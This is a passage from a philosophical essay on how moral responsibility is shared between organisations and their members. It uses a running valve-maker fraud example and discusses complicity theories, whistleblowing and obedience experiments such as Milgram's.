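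It also isn't clear whether he becomes more responsible for the accident or just responsible for more things. Constantinescu and Kaptein say employees become more responsible partly because their behaviour leads others to behave the same way. That sounds like a second wrong, corrupting one's colleagues, rather than greater responsibility for the accident.

Their condition about rules and culture has a strange consequence. They divide up only 100 percent of the responsibility when a company's rules match its culture. So if the company rewrote its manual to tell mechanics to leave worn parts in place, the total would fall, and Mr Jones or the company might get a smaller share. Mr Jones might have a better excuse if the manual misled him. But if he knew the part was dangerous, it shouldn't matter much to his responsibility whether his bosses put their bad advice in writing.

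Constantinescu and Kaptein say that the company's encouragement to do wrong has to be moderate for its blame and its employees' blame to rise together. If the encouragement becomes too strong, they return to dividing responsibility proportionally, and if the company forces people to do wrong, perhaps only the company is responsible. So a company can become more to blame by pushing its employees harder while they become less to blame for giving in. Whether both become more to blame depends on what each party did, knew and could have refused.

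Part of their view still holds, and it is important. A company with a rotten culture and an employee who goes along with it can both be highly responsible. Discovering how bad the company was is no reason to blame the employee less, unless it reveals an excuse for what the employee did.

### Organisations with bad characters

Collins argues in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023) that organisations are real wrongdoers and that their members are literally parts of them, as the engine and wheels are parts of a motorcycle. If she is right, a company has its employees' bodies and is located wherever they are, so Velasquez was wrong to say that it has no body.

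Most earlier philosophers concentrated on organisations' decisions. Collins thinks organisations can also be blameworthy for their attitudes and character traits, and that these needn't match the faults of their members. One of her main examples is the Australian public inquiry into banking, which delivered its final report in 2019. It found that banks had forged signatures, impersonated customers and charged fees to customers who had died. The inquiry condemned a culture of "dishonesty and greed" and called the corporations themselves culpable. But it left open whether prosecutors should focus more on corporations and less on individual advisers.

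A bank could behave greedily even if hardly anyone in it was greedy, so pointing to the forgers' dishonesty and the executives' greed doesn't show that the bank wasn't greedy as well. Suppose most of the staff dislike pushing expensive products on confused customers, but everyone thinks everyone else approves, so they all keep quiet and meet their targets. The bank reliably sacrifices its customers for profit, as a greedy person would. We would miss something about the bank if we only examined the staff one by one, though each of them is still responsible for what he sold.

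Collins also thinks that an organisation can literally feel guilt when its members feel guilty in their capacity as members. This is much harder to accept. If forty employees feel guilty about what their company did, it isn't obvious that the company itself feels guilty too.

When an organisation has to pay for a wrong, she thinks its members should bear the cost in proportion to how deeply they were implicated, rather than equally. This partly answers Velasquez's worry about innocent members. If a court fines the valve maker, the company should cut the director's bonus before it lays off the clerk. In practice, however, the people who decide how to pay a fine are often those most implicated, and they may prefer to lay off the clerk.

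Elsewhere, in *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, Collins treats members as part-authors of what their organisation does and argues that they are excused only if they use their role to signal that they disavow the wrong. That is a reasonable demand on a colleague who knew the technician was faking results, but it looks much too harsh on the clerk, who could hardly disavow something she had never heard of.

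### Who escapes when we blame the company

The main practical worry about corporate responsibility is that guilty people will use it to escape blame. Caulfield and Laufer (2019) think people have largely abused the idea of corporate moral agency to advance their own agendas, though they don't find the idea itself implausible. They also cite an essay by Ian Maitland on how company insiders abuse the idea of corporate personality.

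In 2015, General Motors agreed to pay $900 million to settle an American criminal case over a faulty ignition switch, which the company's own compensation scheme linked to 124 deaths. Prosecutors didn't charge any employees. Perhaps they couldn't have proved that anyone was guilty, but this kind of settlement lets a company use its shareholders' money to end the case.

Refusing to blame companies causes problems too. Suppose prosecutors convict the technician and the engineer, and everyone else at the valve maker goes on setting impossible deadlines. The next technician will be under the same pressure. The dead person's family may also want to know why the company ignored the warnings it received for so long, which the technician can't explain.

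Regulators can order the company to retest every valve, and courts can make it pay compensation, without claiming that it is a moral agent. For many purposes, that may be enough without blaming the company. But many people in the family's position want somebody to admit that they were wronged, and an order to retest valves doesn't do that. If Velasquez is right, the most a company can give them is an official statement that its directors agreed on, which is still worth something if the directors mean it.

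These worries conflict only if blaming the company must reduce the blame its members deserve. If it doesn't, prosecutors can pursue both, as American prosecutors did with Volkswagen, which pleaded guilty in 2017 in the same scandal that sent Liang and Schmidt to prison. Prosecutors have limited time and money, and a company may offer to plead guilty in the hope that they won't charge its executives. That is a good reason for prosecutors to be careful about such deals, but it doesn't change how much blame the executives deserve.

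### The valve maker as a wrongdoer

How much the valve maker itself is to blame depends on facts the technician's defence leaves out. If she and the engineer faked one test and hid it well, the company may be guilty of little more than weak checks. If engineers regularly asked for false results and managers rewarded those who got batches out on time, it is much more plausible that the company itself acted wrongly. A follower of Ludwig would attribute that wrongdoing to the managers instead.

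Either way, the answer does little to excuse the technician. She may learn that the company pressured her more cleverly than she realised, and that could be an excuse. But the fact that the company is also to blame doesn't alone change what she wrote in the log or what she knew when she wrote it.

The director would benefit most if the company could take the blame instead of its members. He had more influence than almost anyone over how the company handled warnings, so when he says that "the system failed", he is partly describing his own work. The clerk, by contrast, isn't to blame whether or not the company is. She may lose her bonus when the company pays the family, but she did nothing that she owes them an apology for.

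If the truth comes out fifteen years later, after everyone involved has retired, the family can still demand an explanation and compensation from the valve maker, which has the old test logs and enough money to pay. The technician is still as responsible for the death as she was when the boiler burst.

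## When belonging to an organisation adds responsibility

Every defence so far would make an employee less responsible than someone who acted alone. Some philosophers argue that working for a company can also add to her responsibility, because she may be complicit in her colleagues' wrongs and have to answer for them.

Suppose a tester at the next bench, who has never faked a result himself, saw the technician change the number and said nothing. If he bears any responsibility for the death, it is because of his connection with the people who caused it. A self-employed tester has no colleagues, so he could not become responsible in this way.

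### Doing one's part

In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) observes that people cause the worst harms of modern life together, and that one individual rarely makes a difference to them. If people are accountable only for the effects they produce, nobody is accountable for these harms. Kutz thinks blaming the institution doesn't help, because institutions ultimately consist only of individuals.

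Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* discusses one of Kutz's examples, the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many planes took part that the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent. Each airman could say that he made no difference and couldn't have prevented the fire.

Kutz answers that a person is accountable for a wrong that others do if she intentionally takes part in it, whatever difference she makes. He calls this the Complicity Principle. To take part intentionally, she needs a "participatory intention", an intention to do her share of something a group is doing. If two friends plan a picnic, one might buy the wine and the other the cheese. Neither causes the other's purchase, but each shops so that they can have a picnic, and either can say "we had a picnic". In the same way, each airman can say "we burned the city".

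Ludwig also bases his argument on what people intend to do together, but unlike Kutz, he holds them responsible only if they contributed something. Skerker (2013), in *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations*, gives the example of a man who rushes eagerly to join a massacre and finds that his gun has jammed. On Kutz's view, the man is complicit in the killings, but he may be less accountable than a friend who murders ten people, because Kutz allows knowledge and effectiveness to make a participant more accountable.

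The man with the jammed gun deserves blame, though perhaps for trying to kill people rather than for the deaths. He isn't very different from the attacker who got stuck in traffic, who didn't seem responsible for the death at all. Kutz's principle is more persuasive when a person did contribute and the only doubt is whether she made a difference, as with the airmen or a third technician who signs for a batch that needs only two signatures.

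### Working only for the wage

Most employees would say that they do their jobs and collect their pay, and few would say that they intend to take part in their company's wrongs. Kutz discusses two people like this, and Pauer-Studer examines his discussion in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*.

Kutz discusses an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it uses them in land mines as well as in ordinary consumer products. The engineer may have doubts about the company's aims, but Kutz thinks his constant dealings with it are enough to show an intention to take part. Kutz also discusses Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on a technology that will probably end up in weapons. The Defense Department pays for the research. Miriam says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of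 the larger project, and that the best explanation of why she says this is that she already accepts she is implicated.

Pauer-Studer objects that this relies too much on psychology. Some people deceive themselves so well that they can think about their work separately from its purpose without any strain. She would rather ask whether an employee's description of her job is coherent, given what the organisation does. If the valve maker's managers overrule every failed test, for example, a tester there can't coherently say that her job is to keep customers safe, however sincerely she believes it.

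Skerker thinks Kutz's standard makes far too many people accountable. On his reading, it makes an accountant who processes the figures for a dirty deal accountable for the deal even if nothing in the figures looked wrong, and a shipping clerk accountable for what the company does with her shipments. Kutz says such people have shaped their conduct as employees of a particular company. Skerker replies that an accountant follows the same professional standards at any company. If joining a group is enough to make a person accountable for whatever it later does, people can be sure of avoiding complicity only if they never join one.

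Skerker (2020), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Action*, distinguishes groups that people form for a particular goal from standing organisations with defined jobs and changing staff. He compares two mechanics. Archer volunteers for a militia because he wants to help it commit genocide, and the militia has him repair trucks. Baker maintains four helicopters on an aircraft carrier, and nobody tells him about their missions. One day, one helicopter attacks enemy troops in an unjust war, another bombs a hospital, a third helps protect villagers from a militia, and the fourth is waiting for spare parts.

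Skerker holds that Archer, a mechanic in a militia committing genocide, is as responsible for the genocide as the men who did the killing. Archer joined to help it in any way he could, and he might have been given a machete if the militia had already had enough mechanics. In Skerker's view, Baker, who also does repairs, is normally responsible only for that work, but he becomes fully responsible for the bombing of a hospital if he knows about it and wants it to happen.

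That leaves out the most common kind of guilty employee, who knows about the wrong and doesn't care either way. The technician wanted the engineer to leave her alone and had no desire for customers to get faulty valves. Ludwig's ten men with buckets only wanted their bonus, and that didn't seem to make them less responsible for the drowning. Skerker does say elsewhere that someone who learns of the wrong and keeps contributing is culpable. Lawson (2013) revises Kutz's principle to make knowledge the general test, so that people are to blame for collective harms insofar as they knowingly participate in them.

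This test gives sensible results for wage earners. An engineer who knows about the land mines can't defend herself by saying she works only for the money, but an accountant who could find nothing wrong with the figures is not complicit. Someone who deliberately avoids finding out shouldn't escape responsibility under the test, for the reasons already given against deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

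### Grading complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a more detailed account in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In a later article, Lepora (2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who plan and carry out the wrong together are co-principals rather than accomplices. A getaway driver, for example, is a co-principal in a bank robbery even though he never enters the bank.

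Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, sets out their formula for an accomplice's blame:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

"Responsibility" here depends on how voluntarily the contributor acted, whether she knew she was contributing and whether she knew it was wrong. "Badness" is how bad the main wrong was. "Contribution" covers how central her part was, how close it came to the harm, whether she could have reversed it and her role in the planning. "Shared purpose" is how far she shared the wrongdoers' aims.

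Suppose we score the fatal fraud at the valve maker 10 for badness. The print-room assistant who knowingly printed the false certificate scores 1 for responsibility, 0.2 for contribution and 0 for shared purpose, so his blame is 2. If a threat had reduced his responsibility to 0.5, his blame would be 1. The clerk knew nothing, so her responsibility and blame are both 0. If a bank teller opens the vault at gunpoint, his blame is also 0, although Lepora and Goodin would still call him complicit.

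These numbers are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the real ones. A single score for contribution also faces the problem Baron and colleagues raised about ranking causes, because one person's part may be more central and another's closer to the harm. The second half of the formula oddly leaves out badness, so sharing the aims of someone who cheats on his expenses adds as much blame as sharing the aims of a murderer.

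The formula is more useful as a list of questions. It shows why a person who doesn't share the company's aim can still be to blame, because the first half can be large even when shared purpose is zero. It also explains how someone can be complicit without making a difference. Lepora and Goodin count a contribution as "potentially essential" if the wrong would have depended on it along some possible path. A back-up assassin makes such a contribution even if the first assassin succeeds, because the first might have missed.

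### Those who decide and those who act

In most companies, one person decides what to do and another does it. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, argues that we usually don't need a special theory to blame the person who decides. Suppose I ask a friend to kill my enemy, thinking there is a 60 percent chance that he will, and he does. I am liable for the death on the same basis as if I had built a killing machine that works 60 percent of the time. It makes no difference that my friend acted freely. By the same reasoning, an engineer who tells a technician to do something harmful can't escape blame by pointing out that the technician could have refused.

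Bazargan-Forward thinks causation can't explain every donor's liability in a case he calls Assassination Fund. A villain asks local criminals for money to hire a hitman, and hundreds of them send small sums, far more than he needs. One donation may go unused. Bazargan-Forward still holds that donor liable for the murder, because the donor made the villain his agent by giving money on the understanding that the villain would hire a killer.

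This relationship is stronger when the agreement is more formal, when more is at stake and when both sides think of one as acting for the other. The stronger it is, the more the person in charge can be liable for, including things the other person foreseeably does while acting for them. An employment contract is fairly formal and safety testing has high stakes, so on this account the valve maker's managers are answerable for a good deal.

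Bazargan-Forward developed the idea of authority-based accountability in a 2022 book, *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability*. Blomberg (2024), in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, explains it with one of the book's examples. An Olympic athlete, Contender, hires Goon to injure her rival, and Goon promises to do it. The promise gives Goon a reason to attack the rival and a reason to disregard most considerations against it. Contender now does the reasoning, and Goon acts on it. So the purpose of the attack is to help Contender win, even if Goon doesn't know why she wants it done, and Contender is accountable for the attack having that purpose.

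Bazargan-Forward (2022) argues in *Establishing a Division of Agential Labor* that a request can also divide the work in this way, even though nobody is bound to grant one. The engineer therefore can't escape responsibility by saying that he only asked. The person who acts is responsible too. The view, as *Divided agency, manipulation, and regret* (2024) describes it, is that the decider's reasons affect whether the other person may do the act and what it reveals about her character. Moving a crate of valves to a back room is harmless in itself, but an employee who knows that her boss wants to hide it from an inspector shouldn't move it.

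Blomberg accepts much of this but thinks the decider's reasons must cause the act. Suppose Goon forgets his promise, then attacks the rival because she insulted him in the street. Bazargan-Forward would still say the attack has the purpose of helping Contender win, and would hold Contender accountable for that. Blomberg compares Goon to someone who decides to exercise so that he'll sleep better, forgets the decision, and goes to the gym a week later because he wants a six-pack. He isn't exercising to sleep better, even though he is doing what he decided to do.

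Blomberg seems to be right. If the technician had faked the test out of laziness before reading the engineer's emailed instruction, the engineer would be to blame for sending it, but he wouldn't be responsible for the death in the way he is if she obeyed him.

Senior people usually give much vaguer orders than the engineer did. Skerker imagines a general who orders his troops to take a valley. A colonel decides that this means seizing a town, and a sergeant sends men into a booby-trapped building there. Skerker thinks we should praise or blame the general for ordering the capture of the valley, not for the raid on that building, which he neither planned nor knew about. But Skerker says that people who give immoral or negligent orders are responsible for what subordinates do to carry them out. If the manager's deadline left no time for real tests, the order was negligent, and he can't treat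 the faked result as the technician's own interpretation of it. Sepinwall (2021) asks what connects executives to a company crime they took no part in, how much blame they bear and whether that blame could justify punishing them.

### Sharing a company's values

Colleagues may also be complicit in one another's wrongdoing without ever giving one another orders. *Moral Responsibility, Shared Values, and Corporate Culture* (Dempsey, 2015) defines a corporate culture as the values that members of an organisation share and hold for their own sake, and that underlie its goals. By sharing these values, members give one another reasons to act on them. If the values will predictably promote wrongdoing, everyone who took part in the culture bears some responsibility for the resulting wrongdoing because they helped bring it about.

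At the valve maker, the sales staff might cheer whenever a batch ships early and joke about fussy testers. None of them has touched the test log. But if people throughout the company admire speed above everything else, they give a technician who is considering faking a result one more reason to do it. Constantinescu and Kaptein's idea that a company and its employees can make each other more responsible also depends on culture, but Dempsey's argument connects the employees with one another.

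Under Dempsey's conditions, people aren't complicit through the culture if they take no part in it, or if its values led to wrongdoing that nobody could have predicted. Larry May's view has no such limits, and might make a bookkeeper responsible simply because she belongs to the company.

An obvious objection is that this still spreads blame too widely. Nearly every company values profit, and valuing profit predictably leads somebody to cheat. If that were enough, almost everyone in business would be complicit in fraud. Dempsey can reply that people acquire only a degree of responsibility, which may be tiny. But giving people a tiny share of blame for every fraud at their company does little to help anyone decide whom to criticise. It would be better to require that the culture make wrongdoing considerably more likely than an ordinary desire for profit does, and that the employee could have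 seen this.

If only sincere believers take part in a culture, Dempsey's account leaves out people who dissent privately. The bank staff who disliked misleading customers but kept quiet didn't really share the bank's values. But by acting as if they did, they gave one another as much reason to go along as true believers would have. It seems more sensible to look at what people encourage than at what they privately value.

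### Refusing, resigning and staying

An employee who objects to a wrong can at least refuse to do her part in it. Refusing would have been enough for the technician to avoid faking the test. It may not be enough for someone who has no part to refuse, or whose colleagues will carry on without her.

The directors voted 5–4 to keep selling the valve. The philosopher Seumas Miller holds that even the losing side in such a vote is responsible for the outcome, because each voter took part with the aim that the majority's decision should be carried out. Skerker disagrees, arguing that a director who votes to stop sales wants a majority only as a way of stopping them. If she had stayed away to prevent a quorum, she would have given up her chance to persuade the others.

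Skerker thinks people who take part in a vote should normally accept the result, out of fairness to the others, unless it is truly terrible. So the four directors aren't responsible for the decision itself, but they can't simply accept it if they have good evidence that the valves may kill someone.

If an employee learns that her organisation is doing something unjust, Skerker thinks she becomes culpable if she keeps contributing to it instead of resigning, and we can fairly ask her to defend a decision to stay. Resigning ends her own contribution, but it doesn't warn customers. It can also remove the one person likely to object next time, just as George's refusal of the job would have left weapons research to a keener chemist.

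Staying to limit the harm can be a good defence. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid workers who give supplies to a warlord because people will starve if they don't. They think this may be the right choice, but that the aid workers should still admit they are contributing to something wrong, despite their good intentions.

Pauer-Studer's main example shows how this defence can fail. Konrad Morgen was a judge in the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. He took risks to prosecute its members for corruption and for unauthorised killings in the camps. He arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders and got a court to issue a warrant for Eichmann's arrest over stolen diamonds. When he discovered the mass extermination of Jews, he thought of fleeing to Switzerland but stayed because he feared the consequences.

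Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz's account fits Morgen badly because Morgen didn't intend to take part in the extermination. He saw himself as an ordinary judge pursuing justice. But the highest judge in his system was Himmler, who had ordered the killings, so justice could not be its aim. Morgen's best-known trial served Himmler, who allowed it to deter camp commandants from corruption. Pauer-Studer concludes that Morgen was complicit because he never left the SS and couldn't coherently describe his work there as anything but service to it.

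This is convincing about how Morgen saw himself, but it is less clear that an incoherent self-image makes anyone responsible for a killing. His helping the SS run better may explain more of his responsibility than Pauer-Studer admits. An employee who stays to limit harm should be able to say what harm she has limited. A tester who stays at the valve maker can do so if the dozen bad batches she catches are held back, but not if managers ship them anyway and show customers her honest records as proof of the company's care.

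### When an employee should go public

An employee who has objected without success may have to tell someone outside the company. The philosopher Richard De George set out the standard conditions for this kind of whistleblowing in his textbook *Business Ethics*. He thinks it is permissible if the employee meets the first three conditions below, and required if she meets all five.

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
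2. She has reported the threat to her immediate superior.
3. If her superior did nothing effective, she has tried the other channels inside the company, going up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

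Michael Davis objected to this approach in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). Whistleblowers often lose their careers, which is a lot to ask of people who merely happen to be able to prevent a harm. They rarely succeed in preventing it, and many reveal wrongs that threaten no further harm.

Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. He thinks an employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily and believes, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious wrongdoing and that her own work will contribute to it if she keeps quiet. She speaks out to avoid being part of the wrong, so the duty holds even if the public is not threatened and she is unlikely to succeed.

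Davis tests the two theories on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttles. Boisjoly worked on the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. In July 1985 he warned his managers in a memo that a failed seal could kill people. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the shuttle *Challenger* was due to launch, he and other engineers argued that the rings might not seal in the unusually cold weather, and the company advised NASA to wait. NASA officials challenged the advice. During a private discussion, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

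Boisjoly didn't go public that night, but he later told the presidential commission investigating the disaster what had happened and gave it his documents. By then the astronauts were dead, so De George's conditions don't explain well why he should have spoken, unless his evidence was needed to make later flights safer. Davis's theory explains it better. On his reading, Thiokol was trying to mislead the government about the causes of the disaster, and Boisjoly's own work would have helped the company do so if he had kept quiet.

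The theories are harder to apply to the night before the launch. Boisjoly feared the sort of harm De George had in mind, and he had objected as forcefully as he could. But he had only hours, he had no proof that the seals would fail, and a call to a newspaper would probably not have stopped the countdown. De George's conditions therefore suggest he had no duty to call. Davis's theory gives no clear answer, because it is uncertain whether an engineer's work contributes to a launch he has just argued against.

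Davis's theory also leaves a gap. Suppose a bookkeeper at the valve maker opens the wrong file and learns about the faulty batch. She may not be complicit, because her work has nothing to do with valves, but she obviously ought to tell someone. Davis could say that she has the ordinary duty anyone has to warn people in danger. That is plausible, but then neither theory is enough alone, because De George's conditions fit people who can prevent a harm and Davis's fit people who are already part of a wrong.

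### Putting someone in charge of the structure

It is better if safety doesn't depend on one brave engineer. Thompson argues that we should spend less effort asking who was responsible for a disaster and more making particular people responsible for the design of the organisation. Attempts to find whoever designed a faulty structure often fail, because many people shaped it over many years and some have left. So he proposes naming overseers in advance to monitor how the organisation works and to correct faults or recommend changes. If they neglect these duties, we know whom to blame for a disaster, even when many other people contributed to it.

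The overseers should be independent and well informed. An overseer who is both can't plead pressure or ignorance, the two usual excuses. But these requirements conflict, because people learn how an organisation really works by spending years in it and making friends there, which makes them less independent.

Thompson still wants investigators to identify individual mistakes, partly to distinguish them from structural faults. He criticises the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks for declining to do so. The commission wrote that its aim had "not been to assign individual blame". One of its chairmen later explained that naming people would have split the commission and ruined its credibility.

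Thompson admits that his solution to the problem of many hands involves more people, but he thinks this is acceptable because their duties are precisely defined. The valve maker might appoint a head of testing who reports directly to the board, reviews how long tests really take and can cancel a deadline. If she knew that the manager was allowing two days for five days' work and she did nothing, she would be to blame for failing to act, even if she had never heard of the technician.

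Companies may appoint someone to take the blame without giving her any power. A head of testing who can only write reports that nobody reads can't prevent anything, and we should blame the people who set up her job that way. Her appointment also doesn't relieve the director of his duty to act on warnings.

### The tester at the next bench

The tester who watched the technician change the number and said nothing didn't help her write it. On Lepora and Goodin's account, he connived at the fraud, but he is complicit only if his silence contributed to it. It would have contributed if she had glanced at him first and he had shrugged, or if the testers had covered for one another for years, so that she knew he would never report her. In either case he did more than fail to interfere.

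If she never noticed him, Kutz could still say that he was taking part in the company's business of selling certified valves, knowing that one of the certificates was false. But that makes him a participant in deceiving customers only if he goes on doing work that supports the deception. Davis's theory raises the same doubt. His work contributes to the wrong if his next job is to file the test results for that batch, but it is hard to say that it does if he spends the week testing a different product.

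He doesn't need to be complicit to be at fault, though. He knew a faulty valve was about to ship and could kill someone. If the batch didn't ship for several days, he had time to speak up, and he could start inside the company, where the risk to him was smaller. He couldn't rely on the engineer, who was behind the false result, but he could go to the manager, then the director, and then the customer or a regulator if they did nothing. An anonymous note with the batch number might have been enough.

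The colleague's job makes his silence worse. A visitor who saw the technician cross out one number and write another would probably have thought nothing of it. The colleague knew what the numbers meant because the company had trained him to test valves, and checking that they were safe was his job as well as hers.

If speaking up would have stopped the batch, then on Thompson's account his silence was one of the causes of the death, and he is partly responsible for it. He deserves less blame than the technician, because she deceived people and he only failed to warn them. He deserves even less if the company had fired the last person who complained. But his blame doesn't reduce hers, and she would be in a poor position to complain that he should have reported her.

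## What experiments show about people acting in groups and hierarchies

The tester who saw his colleague change the number and kept quiet may have assumed somebody else would report it, which would be a case of diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. The students then heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure, which was actually a recording. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the voice fell silent. Of those who thought four other people could hear it, 31 percent did.

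Experiments can test whether people in groups behave worse, whether they feel less responsible, or whether observers blame them less. These effects may not occur together. For example, a person may feel terrible about an order and still obey it, and her colleagues may forgive her even if she feels guilty.

### Who pressed the switch

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of memory. Each participant played a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to carry on.

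Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined the results of 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment in *Meta-Milgram*. In the baseline version, the learner screamed from the next room, and 25 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. In another version, the participant only read out the questions while a second accomplice gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. Most employees who contribute to a harm are more like the participants in the second version, because somebody else performs the final act.

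Milgram's famous baseline result was not typical of his experiments. Across all 21 versions, 43.6 percent of 740 participants went to the maximum of 450 volts. The number who did so was 12 of 40 when they had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate, 9 of 40 when the experimenter left the room, 4 of 40 when two other teachers refused to continue, and 1 of 40 when participants could choose the voltage themselves. That one participant is the closest Milgram came to the self-employed tester, who does harm without anyone telling him to, so instructions seem to have made a large difference to behaviour.

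### Why people obeyed

Milgram thought that people who take orders can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for their actions. Alexander Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, reject this explanation. They think participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the science, an account they call engaged followership. Participants tended to go on when the experimenter said the experiment required it, but typically refused when he said "You have no other choice, you must go on". If they had merely been obeying, the direct order should have been the hardest to resist.

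The dispute affects how much blame an obedient employee deserves. If Milgram is right, she may have lost some of her ability to act on her own judgment. If Haslam and Reicher are right, she did what she thought was worthwhile. They say we should judge such people as followers who knew what they were doing.

Observers who read descriptions of Milgram's versions expected participants to identify more with the experimenter in the versions where more people had in fact obeyed. But *Shock Treatment*, a study that restaged the experiments digitally, points out that Milgram never measured identification, so this evidence depends on the observers' guesses. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend Milgram's theory of the agentic state in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. They argue that the final order failed because it contradicted an earlier promise that participants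 could leave. They also cite research in which people obeyed just as often when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test as when they thought they were serving science.

Grzyb and Dolinski ran a milder version of Milgram's obedience experiment with 80 people in Poland, stopping at 150 volts. Half first taught the learner the material, which was supposed to make them feel partly responsible for his mistakes. Of the 40 who taught him, 31 pressed every switch, compared with 36 of the 40 who only tested him. That difference could easily be due to chance, although those who had taught the learner did need more prompting. The experiment gives only weak support to the idea that people obey less when they feel more responsible.

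Milgram also asked his participants to divide 100 percent of the responsibility for the learner's suffering among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had refused to go on gave themselves the largest share. Those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. This fits poorly with Milgram's view that obedient people hand responsibility to the authority, though people may judge themselves more harshly afterwards than they did while giving the shocks. The question also required participants to divide a fixed total, so we can't tell whether they would have thought of responsibility that way unprompted.

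Recordings of the sessions complicate both accounts. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy studied 136 of them. Teachers had to follow five steps for each shock, including reading out the question and announcing the voltage. Those who obeyed to the end broke this procedure in 48.4 percent of cases, compared with 30.6 percent for those who eventually refused, counting only the period before they stopped. The obedient teachers' most common violation was reading the next question over the learner's screams, so that he couldn't hear it and was bound to get another shock.

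We wouldn't expect people who cared about a study of memory to behave this way. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter's silence as the procedure broke down may have been a kind of coercion. But we can't determine motives from the tapes, and someone who believed in the study might also have rushed through it because he was distressed.

People may also obey because they dread a confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski report an analysis in which, on average, 11.25 percent of participants went to the end in versions of the experiment where they could stop without openly defying the experimenter, and 54.61 percent did in versions where they couldn't. This explanation seems to fit the technician well. She may just have found it very awkward to say no to an engineer standing beside her, even if she didn't believe in the deadline or feel like anyone's instrument.

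### Eight people and eight mice

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) describes an experiment in which nobody gave orders. The researchers offered people in Bonn €10 to let a healthy mouse die, and showed them a video of how it would happen. Some participants decided alone about one mouse, while others decided in groups of eight about eight mice. In the groups, each person who agreed to the killing got €10, and all eight mice died if even one person agreed.

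Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money, compared with 58.6 percent of the 128 who decided in groups. Every mouse in every group died. The researchers also asked group members how likely it was that the other seven had all refused, which would make their own choice decisive. The more likely they thought this was, the less often they took the money.

The researchers got a similar result when people could either keep €10 or have €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. Of the 121 people who decided alone, 39.7 percent kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent of the 120 people in groups, where one selfish choice cancelled everyone's donation. When people in groups played again after learning how their group had done, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points. It hardly changed among people who decided alone.

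Another 240 people chose in turn, and each could see what the people ahead of them in line had done. The first person in each line kept the money about as often as someone deciding alone. Once anyone had kept it, about 95 percent of the people further down the line did too.

The people in groups may not have behaved worse. Someone who is sure that another member will take the money would lose €10 by refusing it, without saving the donation, and a consequentialist might see no point in that. Still, 3 of the 17 people in the charity groups who thought they had no chance of saving the donation refused the money. Perhaps, like Williams, they cared about what *they* did and not only about what would happen.

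The members of a group, though, together created the situation that made refusing pointless. The same is true of the three technicians who would each fake a result because they expect the others to, and these experiments suggest that such cases are realistic. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, as saying that the company would have found somebody else if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it".

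The comparison with a company is limited, because none of the participants had the job of protecting mice. A safety tester has a duty to the people who rely on her tests, and she can usually talk to her colleagues before she decides. The students chose either without knowing what the others would do or after the others' choices were final.

### Bankers tossing coins

In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with up to $20 at stake on each toss. Beforehand, half of them answered questions about their jobs and the other half about things like their leisure time. Those asked about leisure reported winning 51.6 percent of their tosses, about what luck would produce. Those asked about work reported 58.2 percent, so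 some of them must have been lying.

Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and found that reminding them of their jobs had no significant effect. Cohn and his colleagues replied that the banks that agreed to take part may not have been typical. The first bank may also have had an unusually bad culture, or its result, a difference of about two extra winning tosses for every three bankers, may have been partly luck.

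Even if the original finding is right, it isn't evidence of diffusion of responsibility, because each banker tossed the coin alone, with no orders to follow and no colleague to share the blame. If thinking about work made some of them dishonest, the most likely reason is what they had learned to see as normal there, which is closer to Dempsey's point about shared values.

### How responsible people feel under orders

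People don't always answer honestly when researchers ask how responsible they feel, so Emilie Caspar and her colleagues used an indirect measure in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016). When people voluntarily do something that has an effect, such as pressing a key that makes a beep, they tend to think the effect came sooner than it did. Psychologists call this temporal binding, and many use it to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions.

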